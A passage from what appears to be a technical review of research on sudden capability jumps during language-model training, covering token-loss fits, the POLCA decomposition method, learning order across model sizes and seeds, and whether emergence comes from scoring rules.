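Wang and colleagues tried a similar intervention on real text. They trained a 290-million-parameter reference model and estimated when it learned each of a billion candidate tokens. Then they ranked the text samples by the share of tokens the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest-ranked. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

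The gain shows that learning times are informative, but it doesn't require learning to be abrupt, because samples on which the model would improve gradually during those 1,800 steps would also help. A fairer comparison would select samples by how much their loss had fallen between the two steps, without using a sigmoid.

In the second version of the experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted a gradual curve, a power law, to the loss on each whole sample. They used it to predict how much the loss would fall next, and shifted training towards the samples with the largest predicted improvement. A model of the same size then reached a given validation loss about 1.12 times as fast. The loss on a sample averages over many tokens, so it can fall smoothly even if the loss on individual tokens jumps. But the practical benefit was about the same without modelling the jumps.

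Neither version shows when a capability appeared. A model must get a long series of tokens right to write a working program, so predicting one of them better may not change whether the program works. Examining generated text comes closer to showing when a capability appeared. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports an abrupt change in the vocabulary of a 3.6-million-parameter model that its loss curve did not show. But the model learned Shakespeare one character at a time, and the change was from fragments to whole words. To connect token losses with a capability, researchers at least need to know which tokens depend on the same skill.

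### Dividing the loss by direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues developed a method for this called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), which groups examples that seem to benefit from the same change in the weights. A model's weights define a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point along a path. The model may learn the skills behind a polygenic token by moving in different directions. POLCA tries to separate the contributions of these directions in three steps.

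1. It chooses a set of directions in which the loss curves most strongly. At regular checkpoints, it finds the direction of highest curvature that is at right angles to all the directions already chosen. It later discards directions along which the average loss rose over the whole run.
2. It works out how much of each example's change in loss comes from movement along each direction. Between two checkpoints, this is approximately the slope of the loss along the direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes gives a separate curve for each example and direction.
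3. It groups examples whose curves along the same direction have similar shapes. A clustering algorithm finds the groups and sets aside examples that don't belong to any.

In symbols, for an example x and a direction v of length 1, the change assigned to v is approximately

slope(x, v) × d + ½ × curvature(x, v) × d²,

where d is the distance the weights moved along v.

The effects of movements in two directions can offset each other. If one lowers the loss on an example by 0.3 while the other raises it by 0.2, the plain loss curve shows a drop of only 0.1. POLCA shows both changes, so it can reveal abrupt changes that don't appear even in a single token's loss curve.

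### Finding the carried digit

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested the method on sums of two three-digit numbers, using a transformer with about 9 million parameters. To add 358 and 267, the model has to predict the four digits 0625 one at a time. Getting each digit right depends on its position and on whether a 1 is carried from the position to the right. Here 8 + 7 = 15, so a 1 is carried into the tens position.

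Clustering the plain loss curves largely separated the four digit positions, because the model learned them at different times. It did not separate answers with and without a carry. The best cluster was 51% carries, which is close to chance, since 45% of random sums require a carry into the tens place and 49.5% into the hundreds place. With POLCA, the best cluster was 97% carries and contained 74% of all carries, excluding outliers.

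The result is impressive, but the comparison is uneven. The plain loss has one curve per digit and allows one clustering. POLCA started with 50 directions and had up to 50 chances to produce a good cluster. Kangaslahti and colleagues also tried other sets of directions, which helps to show where the improvement comes from:

| How the loss was divided | Carries in the best cluster | Clusters with a "hidden breakthrough" |
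|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 51% | 0% |
| By single weights | 79% | 2% |
| By random directions | 90% | 3% |
| By high-curvature directions, with checkpoints in random order | 86% | 30% |
| By high-curvature directions (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

Random directions recovered carrying almost as well as the carefully chosen ones, although their best cluster contained fewer of the carries. So the model's computation distinguishes carries from other answers, and random directions are enough to show it. But the number of hidden breakthroughs depends heavily on the choice of directions. In the same training run, their share is more than ten times as large along high-curvature directions as along random ones.

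The loose definition of a breakthrough makes this problem worse. For each curve, Kangaslahti and colleagues find the time t at which the change over the next 100 steps exceeds the change over the previous 100 steps by the largest amount. They count a cluster as having a hidden breakthrough if the average of these times comes after step 1,000, when the plain loss has levelled off. Every curve has such a time, even if its changes are small or gradual. For a curve of pure noise, the time would fall anywhere in the 10,000-step run, on average around the middle, so the curve would usually count. When the loss is falling, the published formula also picks the point where the fall slows most, which is the end of a drop rather than its start.

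Noise can't explain all the breakthroughs, because random directions would then produce many too. But training also tends to oscillate along high-curvature directions, as Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge. They remove directions along which the average loss rises, though some oscillation could remain in the others. For each direction, they also remove the examples whose loss rises, on average 2,361 of the 5,000 digits, so every remaining curve ends lower than it started. The evidence would be more convincing if they counted only breakthroughs above a minimum size and sharpness, and compared that count with one from shuffled curves.

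### The method on Wikipedia

To study ordinary language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with 40 million parameters on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They applied POLCA to 12,600 validation tokens, starting with 30 directions and keeping 26. In 22 of the 26, at least one cluster had a simple grammatical description based on the parts of speech of the token and the three before it. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Along the same direction, a cluster of similar phrases from lists moved the opposite way.

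Clustering the plain losses revealed only one simple skill, continuing multi-token nouns, and the only breakthroughs it found came very early in training. Some POLCA clusters showed sudden changes along single directions much later.

Unlike the addition experiment, this one has no answer key. The researchers refined the automatic labels by hand after looking at the ten examples closest to the centre of each cluster. They report the comparison with random directions only for arithmetic. The clusters suggest that the method picks up grammatical patterns, but not that the model learned each pattern suddenly.

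The plain losses on these clusters stayed smooth, so the model's predictions on those tokens improved smoothly on average. A sudden change along one direction could reflect a real internal reorganization whose effects were offset by other changes, or it could be a product of how the method divides a gradual improvement. In either case, testing the model's answers at each checkpoint would show no jump. To distinguish the two, researchers could undo the movement along that direction in the finished model and check whether the model loses the skill on that cluster and little else. Crosscoders, which match a model's internal features between checkpoints, offer a way to look for reorganization without starting from the loss.

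### What a developer could afford

The two methods differ greatly in what they require:

| | Sigmoid fits to token losses | POLCA |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run followed through training | 1.5 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 40 million parameters, 115 million tokens |
| Measured at each checkpoint | Loss on every validation token | Slope of every token's loss along every direction |
| Stored weights | Not needed if the losses are recorded during the run | Needed, to apply later directions to earlier checkpoints |
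| Second derivatives | No | Yes, to choose the directions and correct for curvature |
| Groups tokens by shared changes | No | Yes |

Recording token losses takes little compute or storage. Predicting a token takes about a third of the compute needed to train on it. Testing the K2 Team's 32-billion-parameter model on a million tokens every 250 steps, or about 4,400 times, would have added less than 0.01% to the compute of the run. The full record would have taken up less than 20 gigabytes, and the developer would not have had to keep the weights. Wang and colleagues call their own analysis expensive, but most of the compute went to training more than a hundred models, which a developer who is already training a model would not need to do.

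POLCA would be much harder to use on a large pretraining run. It relies on curvature, which depends on second derivatives, and a full table of these for the 9-million-parameter model would have about 9 × 10¹³ entries. POLCA avoids writing out the table by computing its effect on one direction at a time, but it must repeat this calculation many times to find each direction. Each direction also contains as many numbers as the model has weights. For a 32-billion-parameter model, 50 directions would take up about 3 terabytes at two bytes per number, and 4,400 checkpoints about 280 terabytes. A large company could store that much, but calculating curvature across thousands of chips would probably be the greater obstacle.

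Kangaslahti and colleagues name the curvature calculation and the need for frequent checkpoints as the main barriers to using their method on larger models. Some of the computation looks easy to cut, since leaving out the correction for curvature reduced the share of carries in the best addition cluster only from 97% to 95%. Using random directions would avoid second derivatives altogether, but it revealed very few of the late changes that would interest someone monitoring a run.

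A developer could therefore track token losses now but would have to treat POLCA as a research project. Choosing which tokens to track would still be difficult. A random sample of a million tokens would probably contain none that depend on a skill as rare as the 10,000th in the example with a = 0.5. Before training starts, a team that wants to watch for a dangerous skill would need to collect text that requires it.

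The fits also come too late to give a warning. While a token's loss is still on its first plateau, it looks the same whether or not it will later drop. A sigmoid can reliably locate the middle of a drop only after the loss has passed it, and POLCA groups examples by changes that have already happened. To predict a drop, a team would need learning times from an earlier run that also hold for a larger model trained on different data.

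## Do models of different sizes learn in the same order and at the same time?

Language models of different sizes learn simple skills in broadly the same order. They often learn them after similar amounts of text too, but mainly within families of models that share training data and settings. If both patterns continued up to frontier size, a developer could train a cheap small model first, use it to predict when the large model would learn a capability, and have tests ready by then. If only the order stayed the same, the small model would be less useful, but seeing the large model learn one skill could still suggest that it would soon learn another.

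### From single words to longer phrases

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It covers 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Besides transformers, it includes small models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

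They recorded the probability that each instance gave to about 78,000 words in sentences that were not in the training data. They then compared these probabilities with estimates from n-gram counts, which are based on the n − 1 words before a word, or on the word's frequency alone when n = 1. In every model, the predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then counts of word pairs, then counts of longer sequences, up to the limit of five words. When the three designs trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards.

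Michaelov and colleagues also combined three simple predictors: a word's frequency, its five-word count and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. Early in training, when frequency had its strongest influence, these together explained 86 to 98% of the variation in log-probabilities, depending on the model. After the very first steps, they always explained at least half.

The timing was less regular. Larger Pythia models generally entered each stage earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models the larger one was later. Models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, generally needed fewer steps than Pythia, although each of their steps contained only a quarter as many tokens. The formula for induction heads instead predicts that their smaller batches and shorter contexts would roughly double the number of steps. The training data also differed, so this is not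 a clean test, but a formula that predicts the timing of one change may not work for others.

These stages describe how a model's predictions change overall and are weak evidence about its abilities. The three predictors lost the most explanatory power late in training in the largest Pythia models, which by then were already beating smaller ones on benchmarks. Their advantage presumably comes from the part of their behaviour that word statistics do not explain.

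### The same method in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied the circuits that Pythia models use for four simple tasks. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and another was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The other two were to match pronouns to the gender of a name and verbs to their subjects. At each checkpoint of models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when the rest of the network received misleading input.

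Models of different sizes learned each task at similar token counts. The heads that copy the correct name, for example, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning. On the name task, the learning curves of the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models were closer to the curve of the 160-million-parameter model than to the curves of the sizes in between.

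The individual heads were less stable than the abilities they supported. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model kept solving the task with other heads. Someone monitoring only that head could have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the ability.

Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the method had changed. The finished network solves the name task in three steps: some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a last group scores the remaining name higher than the repeated one. At later checkpoints, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect at each step, and for more than 70% at the last step. The same held for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences in which heads took part. Larger models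 used more components, with a correlation between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

These experiments all used the Pythia models, which share one data set and batch size, so they can't show whether the timing depends on the number of steps, the number of tokens or something in the data. Tigges and colleagues see support for the quantization model's claim that a skill's frequency is linked to when it is learned, but models would also learn frequent skills first if learning were gradual.

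Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked a simpler component, the previous-token head, through repeated training runs of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads emerged around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, at all four sizes, though their locations in the network varied. In larger models they appeared somewhat earlier and strengthened faster. This is mild evidence against the idea that size alone makes a transition more gradual, but Trott tracked only the strongest head in each model, which could change quickly even if others followed slowly.

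### Equal size, different timing

Models of similar size can still learn on different schedules. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared ten checkpoints each from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. Induction heads appeared within about the first 2% of training in all three models. Attention sinks, heads that give much of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains, developed on a different schedule in each.

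| Tokens seen | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–23 billion | – | 0% | 4% |
| about 80 billion | 46% | – | – |
| 104–117 billion | – | 7% | 42% |
| 264–300 billion | 58% | 70% | – |
| End of training | 58% | 81% | 76% |

The percentages are the shares of all heads that had become sinks. Xu describes the jump in OLMo as a sharp phase transition, but the checkpoints on either side of it are 147 billion tokens apart, about 5% of the run. The delay relative to Pythia is clearer than the sharpness of the jump. The models differ in several ways, so the comparison does not identify the cause of the delay.

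Xu also found the turnover in induction heads that Tigges and colleagues had seen. Only about a third of the heads in either a model's first or final set of induction heads were in both sets. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end of training.

### The order of 91 tasks

A direct test of order needs many skills and models from different families. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 small tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, naming a country's capital or translating a word. Some tasks chain two or more operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, each at about 20 checkpoints within the first trillion training tokens. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where a model's accuracy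 was above 80%.

Models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then grammatical forms, then translation, and finally many harder tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 across pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. At 0.81, two models agree about four times in five on which of two tasks came first. The token counts at which models learned the tasks varied much more than the order.

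For a timetable, the relevant comparisons are between a small model and a much larger one:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Ratio of sizes | Correlation of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | 29 | 0.79 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B | 9 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 12B | 4 | 0.91 |
| OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 13B | 13 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-2 7B | OLMo-2 13B | 2 | 0.93 |

In both families, the model closest in size to the largest one best predicts the order in which the largest one learns. The pattern isn't consistent, since the 1.4-billion and 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models agree at only 0.77, but it is a reason to expect less agreement between these models and a frontier model, where the difference in size is much larger.

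The agreement also depends on how we define when a task is learned. When Liu and colleagues instead dated each task to the point where a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They argue, fairly, that a weak model can reach that point without being able to do the task. But using a fixed score favours agreement, because tasks that a model never learns all tie for last place, so two models that fail at the same hard tasks count as agreeing on when those tasks are learned.

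A model should learn the parts of a chained task before the whole, so learning the parts should give advance warning. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the chained task no earlier than any of its parts, and in the other 22 they learned it before at least one part. The 54 include ties, where a model reached the threshold on a part and the whole at the same checkpoint, so the part gave no advance warning.

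Liu and colleagues also reconstructed the learning curve of a chained task from the curves of tasks with similar function vectors, explaining 68 to 84% of the variation on average. However, they computed each task's vector using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The method can therefore reconstruct how a model learned a skill it already has, but it can't predict a skill that no available model has learned.

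### Fifty runs with different random seeds

Recording when and in what order a small model learns things in a single run is only useful if another run of the same model would give similar results. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

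Training followed a very similar course across seeds. In nearly all runs, accuracy and the linguistic information in the network's internal activity began to improve around step 1,000, and most of the linguistic measures levelled off around step 10,000. Final accuracy also varied little, but answers to individual questions varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical answers, and found that it settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, that would mean two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two runs can therefore get similar scores on a benchmark while answering many of its questions differently. The seed can also determine whether a model learns a particular task at all.

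In two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, the loss spiked and benchmark scores suddenly dropped. To see how these runs differed from the rest, van der Wal and colleagues summarized the weights at each checkpoint with simple statistics, such as overall size and spread, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in sequence. The two outliers entered the third state too early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later fell back to an earlier state.

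The departure from the usual sequence began long before the scores fell, so it could be useful for monitoring. States defined on models with as few as 31 million parameters also separated the failed 410-million-parameter runs from the healthy ones. But the regression behind this result was fitted to only ten runs, two of them extreme, so a close fit was easy to get. When van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict final performance from part of a run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The states also track the health of the whole run rather than the arrival of any one skill.

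Repeated runs at larger sizes are rare. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter runs by another group, but the checkpoints from those runs are not public.

### Using the loss as a clock

Neither steps nor tokens reliably show how far along models are relative to each other when their training set-ups differ. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* that loss works better. They studied checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. By the six-times rule, the largest run took about 3 × 10²³ operations, about 15 times as many as the open 12-billion-parameter model.

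Models of different sizes made similar predictions when they had the same validation loss. Their average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two examples in the prompt, also followed nearly the same curve when plotted against perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss). After the same number of training tokens, larger models were more accurate because they had reached a lower loss. To forecast when a large model will acquire a skill, a developer could note the loss at which a small model acquires it and use a scaling law to estimate when the large run will reach that loss.

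Models with equal loss still differed. Xia and colleagues generated texts to which a 125-million-parameter model assigned a higher probability than a 30-billion-parameter model did. These texts were mostly grammatical but implausible. The smallest model kept getting better at predicting them during training, while larger models improved at first and then got worse. On some tokens of ordinary text, a 1.3-billion-parameter model got steadily worse late in training, while larger models got worse and then recovered. In both cases, extrapolating from the small model would have given the wrong direction for the larger ones.

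Xia and colleagues saw no phase change in anything they examined, even in tasks whose scores jumped between finished models of different sizes. But they mostly used averages and classified single tokens by fitting straight lines, methods that detect phase changes poorly.

Loss is an imperfect measure of how far a model's learning has progressed. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that even models with the same architecture and pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks. Xia and colleagues expect the relationship between loss and what models learn to be weaker across models trained on different data. Frontier developers usually change both data and architecture from one generation to the next.

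### Where the timetable ends

A small model can show when abilities appear only down to the lowest loss it reaches, and a frontier run goes lower. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until the loss falls below a threshold. They conclude that extrapolating from models with a higher loss cannot predict every ability. In the OPT models, six tasks improved strongly only once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1, so a model that finished training above that loss would have shown no trend to extrapolate.

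The studies of order and timing used tasks that small models can do, so they could hardly have found otherwise. Tigges and colleagues picked their tasks for that reason and warn that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may behave differently. Liu and colleagues designed theirs so that a 1-billion-parameter model could do them. In the fifty Pythia runs, every model stayed at chance on four of the eight benchmarks, so those runs can't show even the order in which a larger model would learn those four.

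Models of this size cannot learn the skills of most concern, so a small run cannot show when larger models might learn them or where they fall in the order. A developer's previous large model would be a better guide, if the developer kept enough checkpoints, but only for skills that model eventually learned. The three K2-Horizon models that were trained on the same text would allow a longer public test of order and timing than any of these studies, but still well short of frontier scale.

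## Can one capability jump while the loss stays smooth?

Experiments on small models show that a single capability can improve suddenly while the aggregate loss falls smoothly. But many of the best-known jumps come from comparing finished models on all-or-nothing tests, which is weak evidence about how fast one model learns.

There is good evidence that language models' average loss over all tokens improves smoothly, but it doesn't follow that every capability does. A skill that helps on few tokens can jump without visibly changing the average.

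### Twenty steps in a row

Some tasks also succeed only if many steps all go right, so the success rate can stay near zero while the model gets steadily better at each step. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of tasks. At 95% per step, it completes about 36%.

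| Success per step | Loss per step | 5-step task | 20-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 8% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 95% | 82% |

The last column looks like a jump, but multiplication alone doesn't produce a phase transition in training. Write ℓ for the loss per step, −ln p. The success rate is then

success = e^(−nℓ).

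Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% requires ℓ to fall by a factor of about 22, however many steps the task has. Adding steps only lowers the loss at which the rise begins. If ℓ fell in proportion to 1/t, which is much faster than the aggregate loss falls, a rise that finished at the end of the run would have begun when the run was about 5% complete.

Success on a whole task can jump within a run only if success on its single steps also changes quickly. If single-step success follows an S-curve like those Wang and colleagues fitted to token losses, the success rate for 20 steps rises later and takes about 30% less time to climb than the rate for one step. So multiplying the single-step success rates mainly delays success on the whole task and hides early progress.

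The steps of a real task are not independent, and this can matter more than the number of steps. If all of a model's failures fall on the same fifth of tasks, 80% success per step gives 80% success on whole tasks. Models can also correct themselves. A model that always noticed a failed step and could retry it once would get 96% of steps right instead of 80%, and its success on 20-step tasks would rise from 1% to 44%. If a short stretch of training taught a model to catch its mistakes, its performance on many long tasks would improve together.

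### Skills in combination

The same arithmetic applies when a task combines different skills. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The images showed circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The researchers trained the models on only some of the eight combinations, then prompted them to generate the others.

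Three classifiers estimated the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right, and the model's score was the product of these probabilities. A model that guesses all three properties scores 0.125. One that has mastered shape and colour but still guesses size scores 0.5, so the score depends heavily on the last skill learned. Okawa and colleagues found that the ability to produce unseen combinations emerged suddenly, which they attribute to the multiplication. Combinations that differed from the training images in more properties emerged later.

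Part of the suddenness comes from scoring by a product. That scoring is reasonable, since a large blue triangle is the wrong answer to a request for a small one. Okawa and colleagues compare their models to laboratory animals and warn against applying the findings directly to large generative models.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) reach a more optimistic conclusion about combined skills. They start from the scaling laws for loss and a statistical model of how text draws on skills, and derive that competence at combinations of basic skills emerges at "very similar scaling" to competence at the skills themselves. This can be consistent with success rates multiplying when the combinations are small. If a model fails at each of two skills 2% of the time, it fails at the pair about 4% of the time, and halving its failure rate on each skill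 brings the pair down to about 2%. For 20 skills, it would need to cut the failure rate on each about twentyfold to reach the same level. Their theory also assumes the scaling laws instead of analysing the training process, so it can't show how abruptly a skill arrives during a run.

### Jumps made by the scoring rule

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Across finished models of increasing size, scores on such tasks stay near chance up to some size and then rise steeply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that the scoring rule often produces this pattern.

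"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that accuracy can jump even when the loss per token falls smoothly with model size. If an answer of several tokens counts only when all are correct, accuracy is roughly the per-token success rate raised to the number of tokens, so it stays near zero for small models and then climbs. Token edit distance, which counts the wrong tokens, falls smoothly for the same models. The formula assumes that the tokens are independent, which the paper concedes is not really true.

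"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested its argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers appeared to jump, but edit distance on the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers. Small test sets can hide low success rates. A model that completes 1.2% of tasks has about a 30% chance of failing all 100 questions in a test.

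Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had listed there appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the correct option gets the highest probability. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a Google model family. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

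These results show that scores on an exact-match test can rise steeply without a sudden change in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some abilities might still appear abruptly, while others jump because of the metric.

An all-or-nothing score is often the right way to measure whether a model can cause harm. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a dangerous procedure may fail if one step is wrong. A partial-credit score helps forecast when a model will succeed, but it doesn't make success itself more gradual. Even a low success rate may be dangerous if someone can check the results and try again. A model that succeeds on 1.2% of attempts has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. A developer therefore needs a partial-credit score to see progress early, and an all-or-nothing score over enough attempts to catch rare successes, to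 know what the model can already do.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Defenders of emergence have looked for jumps that remain when the score gives partial credit. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports three text-generation tasks from BIG-Bench on which the jump appeared under every available score, including BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with a reference answer. But partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth score, because in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and one version of ROUGE changed sharply with small changes in the error rate per token. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still rejects the claim that emergent abilities disappear when scored differently, and points to jumps in modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and two kinds of translation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes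 the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, have stronger evidence because they followed models during training. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart, less than 2% of a run. Performance improved from the start on eight of twelve benchmarks. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in two languages), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. This threshold applies only to their data and tokenizer.

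They then rescored the two exams with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The threshold remained under both. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but this improvement is misleading. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

and an overconfident guesser does worse. Before the threshold, the models' scores were no better than 0.75. A model can therefore improve smoothly on this measure just by becoming less confident in its guesses. The smooth LaMDA curves could have the same cause if those scores were also no better than guessing.

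Improvement started late, at the threshold, but it was gradual from then on. Even at 32 billion parameters, the benchmark averages did not jump. The threshold may also depend on the test format, since a model has to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions before the test can measure its knowledge. This wouldn't explain the threshold on the mathematics problems, which require a written answer, but only the exact-match score is available for those.

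An average over thousands of exam questions can hide jumps on single questions. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters on one prompt at a time, with ten random seeds per size. The models had to repeat a string, complete a word that had occurred earlier, continue a numbered list or choose the right name in a sentence. In the runs they show, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

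A scoring rule can hardly explain a change this fast. Scoring by probability exaggerates late progress. If the loss on a token fell steadily from 8 to 0 over a run, its probability would stay below 5% for more than 60% of the run. But the rise from 10% to 90% would still take over a quarter of the run, compared with less than 1% here.

Baherwani and colleagues also looked for what the earlier checkpoint lacked. They replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 of its heads with those from the next checkpoint and left everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint could already do much of the remaining computation but was attending to the wrong places. They chose the heads with the largest effect on the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that these heads are responsible for the skill in general.

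Performance jumped at different times on different prompts for the same task, even within one model. The most important attention heads overlapped between prompts about five times as much as chance, on average. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that the model learns a method once but learns to apply it to different prompts at different times. In that case, average accuracy on a benchmark could rise gradually even though the model learned each answer abruptly.

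Their experiments on artificial data suggest that skills that depend on finding a few relevant items in a long context may be more prone to jumps. In one task, the model had to predict each cell in a row from a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, it stayed on a plateau and then dropped, and with rows of 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers steered attention towards the right cells, the plateau nearly vanished at every length. The evidence so far comes only from small models and elementary tasks.

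### Same training, different outcome

The seed also affected when a Pythia model learned a task, and some of the smaller models never learned it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of variation with many more runs in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. In their main experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

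At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one with high accuracy on the longer sums and one with low accuracy. The average accuracy and the share of high-accuracy runs rose gradually with model size over most of the range, but the most common result jumped once the high-accuracy group became the larger one. A researcher who trains one model per size will probably see something close to the most common result, and could mistake a gradual change in the odds for a size at which the ability switches on.

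The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score instead of exact match. For each test sum, they took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, then averaged these losses over all the sums. The first successful runs did appear abruptly, once the networks had three layers or a width of two heads. Most runs at those sizes still failed, and success became typical only at sizes well above them.

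To study larger models, they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained each model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, nearly all the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10%, some still scored near zero and the rest scored 25% or more. At higher shares, all of them scored around 25% or more.

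The runs also formed separate groups by their loss on the MMLU answers, but their overall training losses had a single peak. Two runs with nearly the same training loss could differ in whether they had the skill. The skill was modest, however. Guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, so most of the difference between the groups was whether a model gave a valid answer at all. Because the models had already been pretrained, the experiment shows how they relearn a format and is only indirect evidence about pretraining from scratch.

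Larger models can be less consistent across training runs. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler wrong one. Models with three layers got about 70% of the test sentences that distinguish the two rules right. Most models with six layers got all of them right, but some got none. An average of 70% over several runs could therefore mean that all the models are mediocre or that some succeed completely and others fail completely.

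Random variation between runs is also a reason for caution about *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026), a preprint that claims a transition in how capabilities relate to each other. Amin compares neighbouring model sizes, dividing the change in score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by the change on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. In small Pythia models the ratio is negative, so one score falls as the other rises. Amin says the ratio turns positive above some critical size, with no sign of the transition in the loss.

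For Pythia, the claim rests on eight model sizes and therefore seven ratios. The estimated critical size is 3.5 billion parameters, but the 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, and its upper end exceeds the largest model. Elsewhere, Amin places the transition between 410 million and 1 billion. Dividing both scores by model width reverses the relationship, but Amin concedes that this division can by itself create a positive correlation. Other model families show sign changes at very different sizes, and some show none. The result doesn't establish a phase transition, and it may reflect the well-known tendency of TruthfulQA scores to fall before they rise with size.

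### A model that is trained only once

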